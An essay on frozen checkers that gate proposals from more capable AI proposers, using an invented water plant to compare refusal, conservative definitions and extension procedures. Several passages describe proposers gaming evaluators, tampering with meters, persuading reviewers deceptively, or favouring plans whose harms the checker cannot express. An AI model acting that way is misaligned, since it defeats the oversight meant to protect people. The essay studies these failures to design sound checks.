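# Refusing or Admitting Proposals a Frozen Checker Has No Words For

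## What a frozen checker is and when a proposal cannot be put in its terms

A frozen checker is a program that accepts or rejects proposals from another system, usually a more capable one. Its designers settle its code, axioms and rule of acceptance before any proposal arrives. The other system, called the proposer, may be a search procedure, a language model or an agent that rewrites its own code. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because its suggestions take effect only if the checker accepts the evidence that comes with them. People can therefore keep the checker small enough to read and test while the proposer grows and changes freely. But the designers wrote the checker's specification in one particular set of terms, and a proposer that keeps learning will sooner or later produce a plan that rests on a concept outside those terms. The right response depends a good deal on why the plan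 does not fit.

### Where the split comes from

Theorem proving has long used this pattern. In LCF, a proof system that Robin Milner described in 1972, untrusted code could search for a proof by any method, and a small trusted core validated the result, as Amin recounts in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026). Amin distinguishes the proposer, the gate that checks the proposer's evidence, and the system that the accepted change will modify, and asks of every such design whether the gate itself can change. In Amin's main example it can, through another gate one level up. A frozen checker is the simpler case of a single gate that does not change.

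Work on self-modifying agents arrived at the same split from the side of safety. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two components. A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation *o*. A "suggester", clever but not fully trusted, looks for something better, and returns either an error or an action *a* together with a formal proof that

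EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, fallback(*o*)),

where EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action *a*; if the suggester returns an error or a bad proof, the agent takes the fallback action. So long as the theorems of the proof system are true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback, however bad the suggester is. Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as a starting fallback, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. Their model treats a rewrite of the agent's own code as one more action, subject to the same proof. The design is a close relative of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

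The function EU contains essentially the agent's entire model of its environment, and Fallenstein and Soares take its definition as given. If that definition leaves out some fact about the world, no proof can use that fact, and the agent treats an action that is good because of it the same as a bad one.

Recent systems for AI agents keep the same split and make the same assumption. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) contains a short proof that its controller is safe for any source of proposals, because the controller applies a step only after a trusted verifier admits it. If the verifier rejects the first step, the controller substitutes a repair that must pass the same verifier. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the certificates that automatic logic solvers produce, one of them as fast as the fastest unverified checker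 of its kind. People still have to trust a handful of kernels, compilers and parsers, plus the specifications, which "are where human attention now belongs". Both guarantees are relative to a specification, so neither helps with a plan whose merits the specification has no terms to state.

### The parts of a checker, and an invented water plant

This section uses the example of an invented water plant, and all its numbers are invented too. The plant treats water in batches, and a frozen checker decides which batches go to the town. The checker has five parts, which are useful to distinguish because a proposal can cause a problem in any one of them.

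| Part | What it settles | In the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The primitive terms of the specification, with everything definable from them | Chlorine concentration *c* (milligrams per litre), contact time *t* (minutes), the predicate "disinfected", and ordinary arithmetic |
| Axioms | The statements from which a proof may start | If *c* × *t* is at least 6, the batch is disinfected |
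| Acceptance rule | What the checker demands before it says yes | Release a batch only on a valid proof of "disinfected"; otherwise hold it |
| Resource limit | How long a proof the checker will read | One million steps |
| Link from terms to the world | What makes the symbols stand for things | A meter supplies *c* and a clock supplies *t*; no instrument measures "disinfected" |

Under the axiom, enough chlorine for long enough is sufficient for disinfection, but nothing in the specification makes it necessary. "Disinfected" is a primitive term rather than shorthand for "*c* × *t* is at least 6". So when the checker holds a batch, it has received no proof that the water is clean, but it has not established that the water is foul.

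Freezing a checker fixes more than its axioms. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions under which a system can keep changing its weights, prompts, tools and memory while all its accepted results stay within one class of verifiable results. The admission rule, the interpretation of outputs and the numerical bounds must all stay fixed. Even raising a quota by one requires a new bound and a new proof. By that standard, the plant's frozen checker includes both its limit of a million steps and its axiom about chlorine.

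No proof can establish the link to the world. If the chlorine meter sticks at a high reading, the plant releases dirty water even though the proof is correct. Designers can at least make such dependencies visible. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that write their own extensions, the proof assistant Lean checks each extension, and every proof that relies on how the outside world behaves has to state that reliance as an explicit assumption. For the plant, every proof would begin with the assumption that the meter reads correctly, and someone would still have to check the meter itself.

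### Three proposals and three ways to fail

The first proposal is a pumping schedule that keeps "exposure" at 7 in every batch. The checker has no such term, so it cannot parse the schedule and rejects it. The proposer uses "exposure" to mean *c* × *t*. With that substitution, the axiom applies and "disinfected" follows in a few lines. "Exposure" is only an abbreviation, so any proof that uses it becomes a proof in the original terms when the word is replaced with *c* × *t*.

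The second proposal is an ultraviolet lamp. The proposer wants to cut the chlorine to 1 milligram per litre for 2 minutes, a product of 2, and to shine the lamp on the water until it has received an ultraviolet dose *u* of 40 units. Even if this kills the germs, there is no proof of "disinfected" of any length. The axiom covers only batches with a product of 6 or more, so it is consistent both with this batch being disinfected and with its not being disinfected. A valid proof would have to hold in both cases, which is impossible. A plan that ran the lamp and also kept the product at 6 would pass, but the lamp would play no part in the proof. The missing term is untranslatable because the original vocabulary does not fix it.

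The third proposal is a faster checking program. The proposer has drawn up a year-long plan that releases one batch a minute, and the plant needs the whole plan approved at once. Every batch has a product of at least 6, and the plan uses only original terms. But a year has 525,600 minutes, so at ten steps a batch the proof takes 5,256,000 steps, more than five times the limit. The checker stops at the limit and rejects the plan. The proposer therefore offers a replacement that does the multiplications directly, and argues that it accepts only plans that the old program could in principle accept.

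This last failure is a common result of keeping checkers simple. As *MirrorShard* (2013) notes, a proof language with few features makes the checker small and trustworthy but tends to make proofs large. The alternative is to verify a checking procedure once, instead of having it write out a proof every time it runs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the extreme case, in which a machine may perform a certain action only when it has verified a sentence *A*. The formal proof of *A* may be astronomically long while the proof that such a proof can be constructed is quite short. The machine then has every reason to expect success but is not permitted to act. It also cannot act on a report from an assistant that it built and that reasons in the same formal system. The report establishes that *A* is provable, but by Löb's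 theorem the machine cannot in general infer *A* from this. Weaver points out that the designers could let a proof that *A* is provable license the action too, which handles these two cases though not some harder ones. But this changes the acceptance rule, so it cannot be done once the checker is frozen.

All three rejections keep the water in the tank, but they differ in what it would take to undo them. Admitting "exposure" adds nothing to the checker's authority, meaning what it can approve, however slowly or inconveniently. The faster program, if the argument for it is right, accepts only plans that the old one would have accepted given more time, although in practice the plant will release water that it would otherwise have held. But the original axioms gave no grounds for releasing a batch with a product of 2 because of the lamp, and no amount of extra computing would have supplied any.

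### Telling an abbreviation from a new idea

A proposer could present ultraviolet dose, perhaps in good faith, as shorthand for something the checker can already express. Logicians test such claims with Padoa's method, which is to look for two situations that both satisfy everything the theory assumes and agree on every original term, but differ on the new one. If such a pair exists, the new term cannot be defined in the old ones, because any definition would have to give the same answer in both situations.

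Any two batches with *c* = 2 and *t* = 3 have the same exposure, 6, so by the axiom both are disinfected. They can still differ in ultraviolet dose, *u*. If one flows past a dark lamp and the other past a lit one, the first receives a dose of 0 and the second receives 40. Because the two batches have the same concentration and contact time and are both disinfected, no formula built from the plant's original terms can be equivalent to ultraviolet dose.

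Assuming that a dose of 40 or more disinfects water does not rule out the same pair of batches. Both were already disinfected, so the assumption is true of both, and they still differ on *u*. Such an assumption, called a bridge principle, connects the new term to an old one without defining it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory*, a theory *implicitly* defines a new predicate if any two of its models that have the same elements and interpret the old symbols alike also interpret the new predicate alike. It *explicitly* defines the predicate if some formula in the old symbols picks out the same things as the predicate in every model. Padoa's method uses the fact that explicit definition entails implicit definition. Beth's theorem is the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". If a first-order theory implicitly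 defines a predicate, it also explicitly defines it. Evert Beth found the theorem while thinking about Padoa's method in the foundations of geometry, according to van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*. So for a checker with a first-order specification, either the new term has a definition in the old terms, or there are two models that agree on the old terms and differ on the new one, which shows that it has none.

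Whether a new term can be defined in the checker's vocabulary depends on the background theory. Suppose the engineers wire the lamp to the chlorine pump so that the dose is always 20 times the concentration. If the theory includes the law *u* = 20*c*, the pair above is ruled out, since both batches with *c* = 2 now receive 40, and ultraviolet dose becomes definable. But that law is itself a new claim about the world, stated partly in the new vocabulary, and it holds only while the wiring stays the same. So somebody must still accept something new, now the law instead of the term.

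A regularity at one site can also be mistaken for a definition. Van Benthem gives a small theory in which a predicate P applies either to exactly the things that are L or to exactly the things that are not. In a water-plant version, the lamp runs exactly when the chlorine pump runs in some plants, and exactly when the pump is off in the others. In any single plant's log, "lamp on" would look like another way of stating a fact about the pump, but that definition would be backwards in plants of the other kind. Padoa's test covers every situation the theory allows, and a year of one plant's records includes very few of them.

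Some terms can be defined in the checker's vocabulary, but only by definitions too long to use. Van Benthem remarks, about philosophical disputes over reduction, that a definition may be too unwieldy for limited beings to grasp or work with. The same problem can arise for a checker with a limit of a million steps. A new term may in principle abbreviate an expression the checker already accepts, but writing out that expression may push every proof that uses the term past the limit.

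### When the proposer's model of the world changes

So far, the proposer has added to the old terms without changing their meaning. A deeper change replaces the picture of the world in which those terms made sense. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the result an ontological crisis. An agent's goal refers to the states or objects of one model, so the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent moves to a better model. His example is an agent that is taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and which perhaps does not refer to atoms at all, it is unclear how the agent should evaluate anything.

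De Blanc's remedy is to map the states of the new model to those of the old one, and to value each new state according to the old states it maps to. He chooses this map, which may be probabilistic, and a second map in the other direction so that each model can reproduce the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. In his example, an agent wants to be at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor turns out to have five places. In the best of ten runs of a simple search, the ends of the new corridor mapped to the ends of the old one, and the middle place mapped to each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is how most people would have translated it.

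De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with finitely many states and becomes intractable for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves to others the case in which they change. The lamp is such a case because it comes with a new switch and a new dose meter. The obvious map from the proposer's model back to the checker's would drop *u* and send lamp-treated water to the old state "concentration 1, time 2". The old specification would apply to that state without difficulty, and the lamp would get no credit.

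In a frozen checker, de Blanc's problem takes an unusual form because only the proposer's model changes. The mismatch appears when a plan made in the proposer's model has to be proved in the checker's. The checker often rejects such a plan, but it can also accept a bad one, because freezing its vocabulary doesn't keep its existing terms accurate. For example, the proposer's improved chemistry might show that what the meter reports as chlorine is two substances, one a strong disinfectant and the other a weak one. The checker's *c* treats the two as one, so a batch full of the weak one can satisfy the axiom and stay dirty. Nothing triggers a refusal, because the proposal contains no unfamiliar terms.

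One way to avoid this problem is to state the goal purely in terms of inputs, which do not go out of date when theories change. For example, the plant could release water whenever a germ counter reads zero. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because builders care about the environment, and a signal is only a proxy for it. The agent may try to manipulate that proxy, and a proposer judged by the germ counter has a reason to interfere with it.

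Later work has looked for conditions that guarantee translation will succeed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that have learned different models of the same environment but make the same predictions about it. They give conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of the other's. The guarantee still holds when there are small errors in the conditions. But it assumes that the agents agree about the observable facts, and the lamp's proposer makes predictions about a dose meter that the checker doesn't have.

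### The policies

The plant can respond to a proposal outside its checker's terms in several ways. It can refuse, and hold the water until someone supplies a proof in the original vocabulary. It can admit new words by definition, provided the addition is a conservative extension, meaning that it proves nothing in the old vocabulary that was not already provable. It can let the checker approve its own replacement, given a proof that the new program accepts nothing the old one could not in principle accept. Or it can let people approve a new primitive term, such as ultraviolet dose, together with a bridge principle that ties it to "disinfected". Each policy except refusal needs an extension procedure, a rule fixed in advance for who makes the change, how, and on what evidence. A plant may well adopt more than one of these policies and refuse whatever they do not admit.

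## The case for refusing what the original terms cannot express

Under a policy of refusal, the water plant holds every batch that relies on the ultraviolet lamp, however good the evidence for the lamp is. Nobody can make an exception, and defenders of refusal consider this its main advantage.

### Why leave no way to amend the checker

The argument begins with soundness. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, the last statement is true, no matter who found the proof. A more capable proposer will find more proofs, but the designers settled which statements have proofs when they froze the axioms and rules. So if the town receives foul water, investigators need to check only the chlorine axiom, the logic, the checker's code and hardware,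 the meter and the clock.

An extension procedure would add people or further programs to that list. The proposer may be the only party that understands the new concept, and would then supply much of the evidence for admitting it. If the proposer is deceptive or mistaken, its skill at explanation becomes a danger. Under refusal, that skill does not help the proposer, although it may still try to tamper with the meter.

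Experience with theorem provers suggests that amending a checker is risky. In *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, Harrison (1995) reports that "obviously sound" rules added to a prover's trusted core are frequently unsound in practice. He describes the temptation to add just one more, and then to assume that any number of such additions will be harmless. A single axiom that contradicts the existing ones makes every statement provable, including that every batch is "disinfected".

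Another argument for refusal is that the standard of safety should stay separate from the system it judges. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a criterion that was redefined to match whatever the system did would certify everything. Few extension procedures would go that far, but if the proposer requests every amendment, the criterion may drift towards what the proposer already wants to do.

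Wrong refusals happen too, but they usually cost less than wrong acceptances. Suppose that wrongly holding a batch costs the plant *b*, wrongly releasing one costs *L*, and the claim that the lamp disinfects water is false with probability *p*. Accepting lamp-treated water has the lower expected cost only if

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *L*).

If a foul batch costs 1,000 times as much as a held one, *p* must be below about one in a thousand. The original axioms provide no information about *p*, so the estimate has to come from outside the checker, quite possibly from the proposer.

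This reasoning assumes that doing nothing is safe, which stops being true at the plant once the tank runs dry and people start drinking from the river. Holding a batch may then do as much harm as releasing a bad one, and the inequality allows a *p* of up to one half. The case for refusal also assumes that the original terms already cover the harms that matter, but the plant's specification covers only germs.

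### Every automatic gate loses something

Critics of refusal can always point to good proposals that were rejected. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that any sufficiently general automatic gate must reject some good proposals. They represent agents as programs. A program *p* has score *J*(*p*) = 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and *J*(*p*) = 0 otherwise. A program *q* is a strict improvement on *p* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The gate *V* is a program that takes the pair (*p*, *q*) and always halts, outputting 1 to accept the change from *p* to *q* or 0 to reject it. The gate is sound if it accepts only strict improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

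Theorem 1 states that no gate is both. For the proof, take any gate *V* and let the current program *p* output 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0. Now build a candidate *q* that runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*) and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. Its score is 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
- If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. Its score is 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

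The candidate *q* is good if *V* rejects it and bad if *V* accepts it. To run *V* on itself, *q* needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Because *V* always halts, *q* halts too.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit bad candidate, which they treat as the formal version of a proposer that games its evaluator. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to err up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

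A gate that accepts only proved improvements is sound if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many true improvements. A computer could list everything the gate would accept by trying all proofs in turn. No computer can list all the true improvements, because that would require establishing that each program with a score of 0 never halts with output 1, and some of these programs run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many true improvements, adding them to the list of accepted ones would make it complete, which is impossible.

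So the defender of refusal can fairly reply that a sound gate must turn away some good proposals. But a gate that rejects everything is also sound, as Moser and colleagues note, and the theorem does not show that unfamiliar vocabulary is the best reason for turning good proposals away. The gate's own terms (program, input, output) completely describe the candidate *q*, so it contains no unfamiliar vocabulary. The plant loses the lamp for a different reason, and that loss is in addition to any the theorem forces.

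The theorem also does not favour refusal over its rivals. It applies equally to an automatic gate that admits definitions or proved replacements, but not to a gate that consults a person, which is not a computable procedure. It also depends on programs having unlimited time to run. Moser and colleagues show that with a time limit on each candidate and a finite list of candidates, a program can test them all and return an improvement whenever the list contains one. The troublesome *q* fails here because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, which would exceed the limit. This guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise over repeated updates while the true score falls. Still, a plant that could test every proposal within fixed limits could not use Theorem 1 to justify its refusals.

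### Translate or be refused

Harrison defends a long-established practice that comes close to refusal, in which users can write new proof methods for a theorem prover, but those methods must unpack into its existing core rules. He compares this with two other ways to extend a prover. Its suppliers can add new rules to the trusted core, or users can prove within the prover that the code for a new method is correct and then install that code. Harrison favours unpacking, at least for HOL, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition.

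HOL has a core of eight primitive rules, and its programming language allows only those rules to create an object of the type "theorem". Users can therefore write proof methods of any complexity without asking anyone to verify them. An error in a method may stop it from producing a theorem, but cannot make it produce a false one as long as the core is correct. A frozen checker with the same policy would let a proposer use any concepts to find a proof, but would refuse the proposal unless the proof was translated into the original terms.

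Even a core this small needs scrutiny. Harrison reports that a researcher who formalised the notion of a HOL proof found a few errors and obscurities in the logical core. Finding them was feasible partly because the core was so small.

Davis and Schwartz, whom Harrison quotes, complained in 1979 that this approach lets in no really new rule of inference, which a defender of refusal would call its purpose. Most of the other critics complained about speed, and Harrison replies that they had little evidence. In many methods, most of the work is search, which needs no formal proof. A program may search millions of formulas for a contradiction and then submit a short derivation of it. As a deliberately hard test, he used only the primitive rules to implement binary decision diagrams, a technique for checking logical formulas that relies on shared data structures. This version ran about 40 times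 slower than a direct one. He knew of no practical method that unpacking had clearly made unworkable, though he concedes that arithmetic on large numbers may be much slower and that his conclusions may not extend beyond HOL.

A factor of 40 matters more when the checker has a fixed limit. If unpacking lengthened proofs by that much, a 30,000-step argument would grow to 1.2 million steps, and the water plant's checker would stop before the end. A larger gap in the analogy is that Harrison is discussing new methods for proving statements that HOL can already express. His evidence suggests that little is lost when a strict checker demands a full translation of "exposure", but it does not help with the lamp, which has no such translation.

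### Starting from lower-level terms

Designers can reduce the number of untranslatable terms by choosing a very basic original vocabulary, in which more later terms can be defined. The best-developed example is a form of proof-carrying code, in which a supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the receiving computer's safety policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early versions built into the checker's logic the rules of one type system, a scheme for classifying data to rule out errors. Appel and Felty (1999), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, instead let the supplier choose a programming language and prove its type rules as lemmas in a fixed logic.

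*Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) sets out the resulting design. It uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties, with a few axioms of arithmetic. A machine state consists of registers and memory, each a function from integers to integers, and a "step relation" links each state to the next. The designers express the safety policy by removing steps from this relation. If a program may read only addresses 0 to 999, then a state in which it is about to read address 1,000 has no successor. A state is safe if every state reachable from it has a successor, and a program is safe if, wherever in memory the computer loads it, it starts in a safe state.

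The supplier must define every other concept in terms of these foundations. In return, it can use a type system that the checker's designers had never heard of. Appel and Felty's first model of types could not handle data that a program changes in place, or certain recursive types common in object-oriented programming. Appel and David McAllester later covered the recursive types by treating a type as a set of pairs, each containing a value and a number of execution steps for which the value behaves as it should. This was a new definition in the old logic, so the checker needed no new axiom. Such definitions can take a lot of work. Appel reports that data changed in place stumped his group for over a year. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, work began in 1999 and all the pieces were in place by 2005.

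Appel and a colleague specified only a subset of the instructions of the Sparc, a real processor, and the design's safety policy also refuses any unspecified instruction as illegal. Appel observes that this refusal may inconvenience compiler writers but cannot compromise safety.

The approach works so well partly because it defines "harm" narrowly. A harmful program is one that uses resources without authorisation, reads private data or overwrites valuable data, and the designers can state all of that in terms of addresses. A program that stays within its own memory but miscalculates everyone's wages would pass. There is no agreed definition of harm to people in such basic terms, and a larger set of primitive terms would allow more definitions without helping designers choose between them. If the water plant's designers had started from molecules and light, they could have defined ultraviolet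 dose. But to define "safe to drink", they would also have had to decide which changes in a body count as illness and how much risk is tolerable, and then freeze their answers.

Low-level terms for the physical world can also go out of date, as atoms did for de Blanc's agent. A processor is easier to describe because people designed it to follow a written specification.

### Staying close to approved examples

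The plant's specification also fails in a different way when the proposer looks for the quickest schedule and proposes 40 milligrams of chlorine per litre for one minute. The product of concentration and time is 40, the proof of "disinfected" takes a few lines, and the checker approves water that is free of germs but has too much chlorine to drink. Every term in the plan was in the original vocabulary, but the axiom covers far more than the ordinary batches it was written for.

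Some alignment researchers propose preventing this by drawing concepts narrowly around approved examples. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in Arbital's wiki on AI alignment, illustrates the idea with numbers. Someone has a concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but so do "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and the narrower "primes from 3 to 19". A conservative learner prefers a simple rule that admits as little as possible. It would not just list the four approved numbers, because a list is not a simple rule and would never admit anything new.

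Arbital describes an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five good ones. If it learns only the simplest boundary between burritos and other things, its trainers must think of every poison in advance and supply a counterexample for each. A narrow concept that stays close to the five examples may exclude poisoned burritos without mentioning poison, because none of the five contained any. Plans can be kept narrow in the same way, so that the AI buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building a burrito with nanomachines. At the water plant, a checker that stayed within the range of past batches, say 1 to 4 milligrams per litre, would reject a concentration of 40 even though it has no term for "drinkable".

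The designers of a frozen checker would have to decide in advance how narrow to make the concept, which is hard. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples. The simplest concept may include absurdly tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest admits only the 10,000 originals, and the system can make nothing because it cannot copy them exactly. They want a concept between these two, but are unsure whether "conservative concept" names a natural category. In the example with numbers, the approved cases do not determine whether 9 belongs.

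Arbital also suggests flagging unusual steps for a user to check, but this would reopen the human channel that refusal was meant to close. The entry acknowledges that a powerful search may find dangerous cases even within a narrow boundary.

### When the plan is expressible and the harm is not

Suppose the proposer now has to cut costs and switches the plant to cheap raw water from a river that carries lead. It treats each batch with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre for 4 minutes. The product is 8, both figures are typical of past batches, and the proof is valid. A narrow concept defined over concentration and contact time gives no warning, because lead affects neither. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about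 one of them.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on only a fixed set of inputs. For any such verifier, a safe program can be modified to be unsafe on an input outside the set without changing the verdict. He describes the problem as one of restricted vocabulary, although his theorem concerns unobserved inputs, not missing words. The plant's case has the same structure because the two batches agree on every original term, but only one contains lead.

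The soundness argument for refusal does not cover plans whose benefits are familiar but whose harm is unfamiliar. Refusal stops a plan that can't be justified without an unfamiliar term, as with the lamp. But a proposer can justify a plan with familiar benefits without mentioning the new term, so the checker has nothing to refuse. A proposer under pressure to get plans approved will therefore do better with plans whose harm the checker has no terms for. The designers could demand a proof that the plan changes nothing else of importance, but they would need terms for everything else of importance to state that demand.

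Appel's checker comes close to meeting that demand because his model treats registers and memory as the whole state of the machine, and any step the model leaves out is illegal. But the step relation cannot describe a physical memory error, which changes stored data without any instruction to do so. A 2003 paper from the project, by Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Appel, is about using such errors to attack a virtual machine.

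## The case for admitting new words by definition

The water plant could let its proposer use new words without changing the checker's authority, as long as the checker can translate every statement that uses them back into the original vocabulary. "Exposure" meets this condition. If the plant refuses new words, the proposer has to replace "exposure" before submitting a proof. If the plant admits definitions, the proposer submits the definition with the proof, and the checker works with both.

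The checker inspects only the form of a new word's definition, so nobody has to judge whether the concept is a good one. The designers can write that inspection into the program before they freeze it. The plant then has a procedure for adding words that needs no committee and no evidence about the world, so a proposer cannot get a word admitted by persuasion.

### Eliminability and non-creativity

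Let *T* be the checker's original axioms and *D* the definition of a new term. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and ↔ means "if and only if". A proper definition meets two conditions.

- **Eliminability.** For every sentence *A* that uses the new term, there is a sentence *B* in the original vocabulary such that *T* + *D* ⊢ *A* ↔ *B*.
- **Non-creativity.** For every sentence *B* in the original vocabulary, if *T* + *D* ⊢ *B*, then *T* ⊢ *B*.

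Non-creativity is the same thing as being a conservative extension. Suppes's *Definition II* (1991) credits both conditions to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski. This is the usual attribution, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls it a mistake.

For the plant, write *c*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) for the chlorine concentration and contact time of a batch *x*. The proposer's definition is

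exposure(*x*) = *c*(*x*) × *t*(*x*).

The word "exposure" is eliminable because the checker can replace it with its definition in any sentence. "Every batch with an exposure of at least 6 is disinfected" becomes "every batch for which *c*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) is at least 6 is disinfected", which is the original axiom.

The definition is also non-creative. Suppose a proof uses "exposure" to conclude that batch 7 is disinfected. If we replace the word with *c*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) throughout, the definition becomes the statement that *c*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) equals itself, which is provable by logic alone. The original axioms and the conclusion don't contain the word, so they stay the same, and each step still follows from earlier ones by the same rule. The result is a proof from *T* alone that batch 7 is disinfected. Anyone who distrusts the extended checker can check that proof with the original one, provided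 the proof fits within the limit of a million steps.

As Suppes explains, a theory introduces its definitions in a fixed order, and each may use only the primitive terms and the words already defined. The checker can therefore remove the defined words in reverse order, however many there are.

### Definitions that fail

Suppose the proposer wants a word for batches that have had enough chlorine, and submits

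well-exposed(*x*) ↔ *c*(*x*) × *t* ≥ 6.

The right-hand side of this definition has *t* where it should have *t*(*x*), an error a tired reviewer might well miss. The bare *t* is a variable that can take any value, not the contact time of batch *x*, and the definition has to hold for every value. For a batch with a concentration of 2, the product is 6 when *t* is 3, so the batch is well-exposed. When *t* is 1, the product is 2, so the same batch is not well-exposed. From this contradiction the proposer can prove that any batch is disinfected, and the plant would then release it.

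Suppes derives a contradiction in arithmetic from the same mistake in the definition "*R*(*x*) if and only if *x* + *y* = 0". His rule for defining a property or relation forbids it. The variables on the left must all be different, and the right side may contain no other free variables and only primitive or previously defined terms. A program can check all of this by reading the definition once.

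The stray variable also shows that a definition is more than shorthand. Mathematicians often omit a variable they are not currently interested in, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and this is harmless while everybody has the same value in mind. It causes problems once the shorthand becomes a predicate that a proof may apply to any batch in any sentence.

Other bad definitions cause no contradiction but add assumptions. Suppose the proposer writes "let *r* be a batch with a product of at least 6". From this the checker can prove that some batch is disinfected. That does not follow from the original axioms, which would be true even if the plant had never treated any water. Suppes gives a mathematical example, a theory with one operation ∘ and one axiom, that the operation is associative. If someone defines *e* by the equation *x* ∘ *e* = *x*, it follows that something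 exists which leaves every *x* unchanged, and associativity alone does not imply this. Defining a name therefore requires a proof, from the existing axioms, that exactly one thing fits the description, and defining a function requires the same proof for every input.

A circular definition can produce a contradiction or fail to eliminate the word it defines. "A batch is doubtful if and only if it is not doubtful" is a contradiction. "A batch is doubtful if and only if it is doubtful" proves nothing new, but each attempt to replace the word brings it back. Some definitions only look circular. The proposer might define a running total by saying that it is 0 after 0 minutes and that each further minute adds *c*(*x*). The word "total" appears on both sides, but each total depends only on the one for the minute before, and after *n* minutes the total is *n* × *c*(*x*). Ordinary arithmetic proves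 that definitions of this kind are equivalent to non-circular ones.

In standard first-order logic, every definition that satisfies both conditions is equivalent to one in the strict form, so requiring that form excludes nothing essential, even if it rejects looser definitions that might be harmless.

### A word that makes everything provable

Arthur Prior gave the best-known warning against inventing words freely in *The Runabout Inference-Ticket* (1960), a paper of two pages. His target was the idea that the rules for using a logical word are enough to give it a meaning. "And", for instance, seems to mean what it does because people may infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* together with *B*, and may infer either part from the whole. Prior proposed a new word, "tonk", with two rules of its own:

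1. From *A*, infer "*A* tonk *B*".
2. From "*A* tonk *B*", infer *B*.

Let *A* be "2 + 2 = 4" and *B* be "batch 7 is disinfected". From *A*, the first rule gives "2 + 2 = 4 tonk batch 7 is disinfected", and from that the second gives "batch 7 is disinfected". This derivation uses no meter readings for batch 7. The first rule resembles a rule for "or", and the second resembles a rule for "and". But when *A* is true and *B* is false, the first rule requires "*A* tonk *B*" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

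Nuel Belnap replied in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962) that people who introduce a word already have a practice of inferring some statements from others, and the new word's rules have to fit that practice. Hjortland and Standefer, in *Inferentialism structure and conservativeness*, state his test in general form. An extended system is conservative if every inference it allows between statements without the new word was already allowed in the old system. "Tonk" fails because it lets you infer "batch 7 is disinfected" from "2 + 2 = 4". Neither statement contains "tonk", and the old rules did not allow the inference. Adding "tonk" would be conservative only if the old system already let you infer any statement from any other.

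Belnap's comparison with arithmetic, which Murphy (2016) reproduces in a blog post, shows how innocent a bad addition can look. Define an operation "?" on fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, so that

*a*/*b* ? *c*/*d* = (*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *d*).

Suppose we define a/b ? c/d as (a + c)/(b + d). Then 1/2 ? 1/1 is 2/3. But 1/2 equals 2/4, and 2/4 ? 1/1 is 3/5, so 2/3 equals 3/5 and arithmetic is inconsistent. The definition gives different answers depending on how someone writes the fraction. Requiring exactly one output for each input would have ruled it out.

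Philosophers still argue about what "tonk" proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* discusses problems for the proposal that a logical word exists exactly when its rules are conservative. *Talking with Tonkers* argues, against the consensus, that Prior's example does not refute the view that any set of rules can give a word a meaning. The designers of a checker do not need to settle this dispute, because a plant that adopted "tonk" would release every batch whether or not the word means something to those who adopt it.

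### Why conservativeness is not enough by itself

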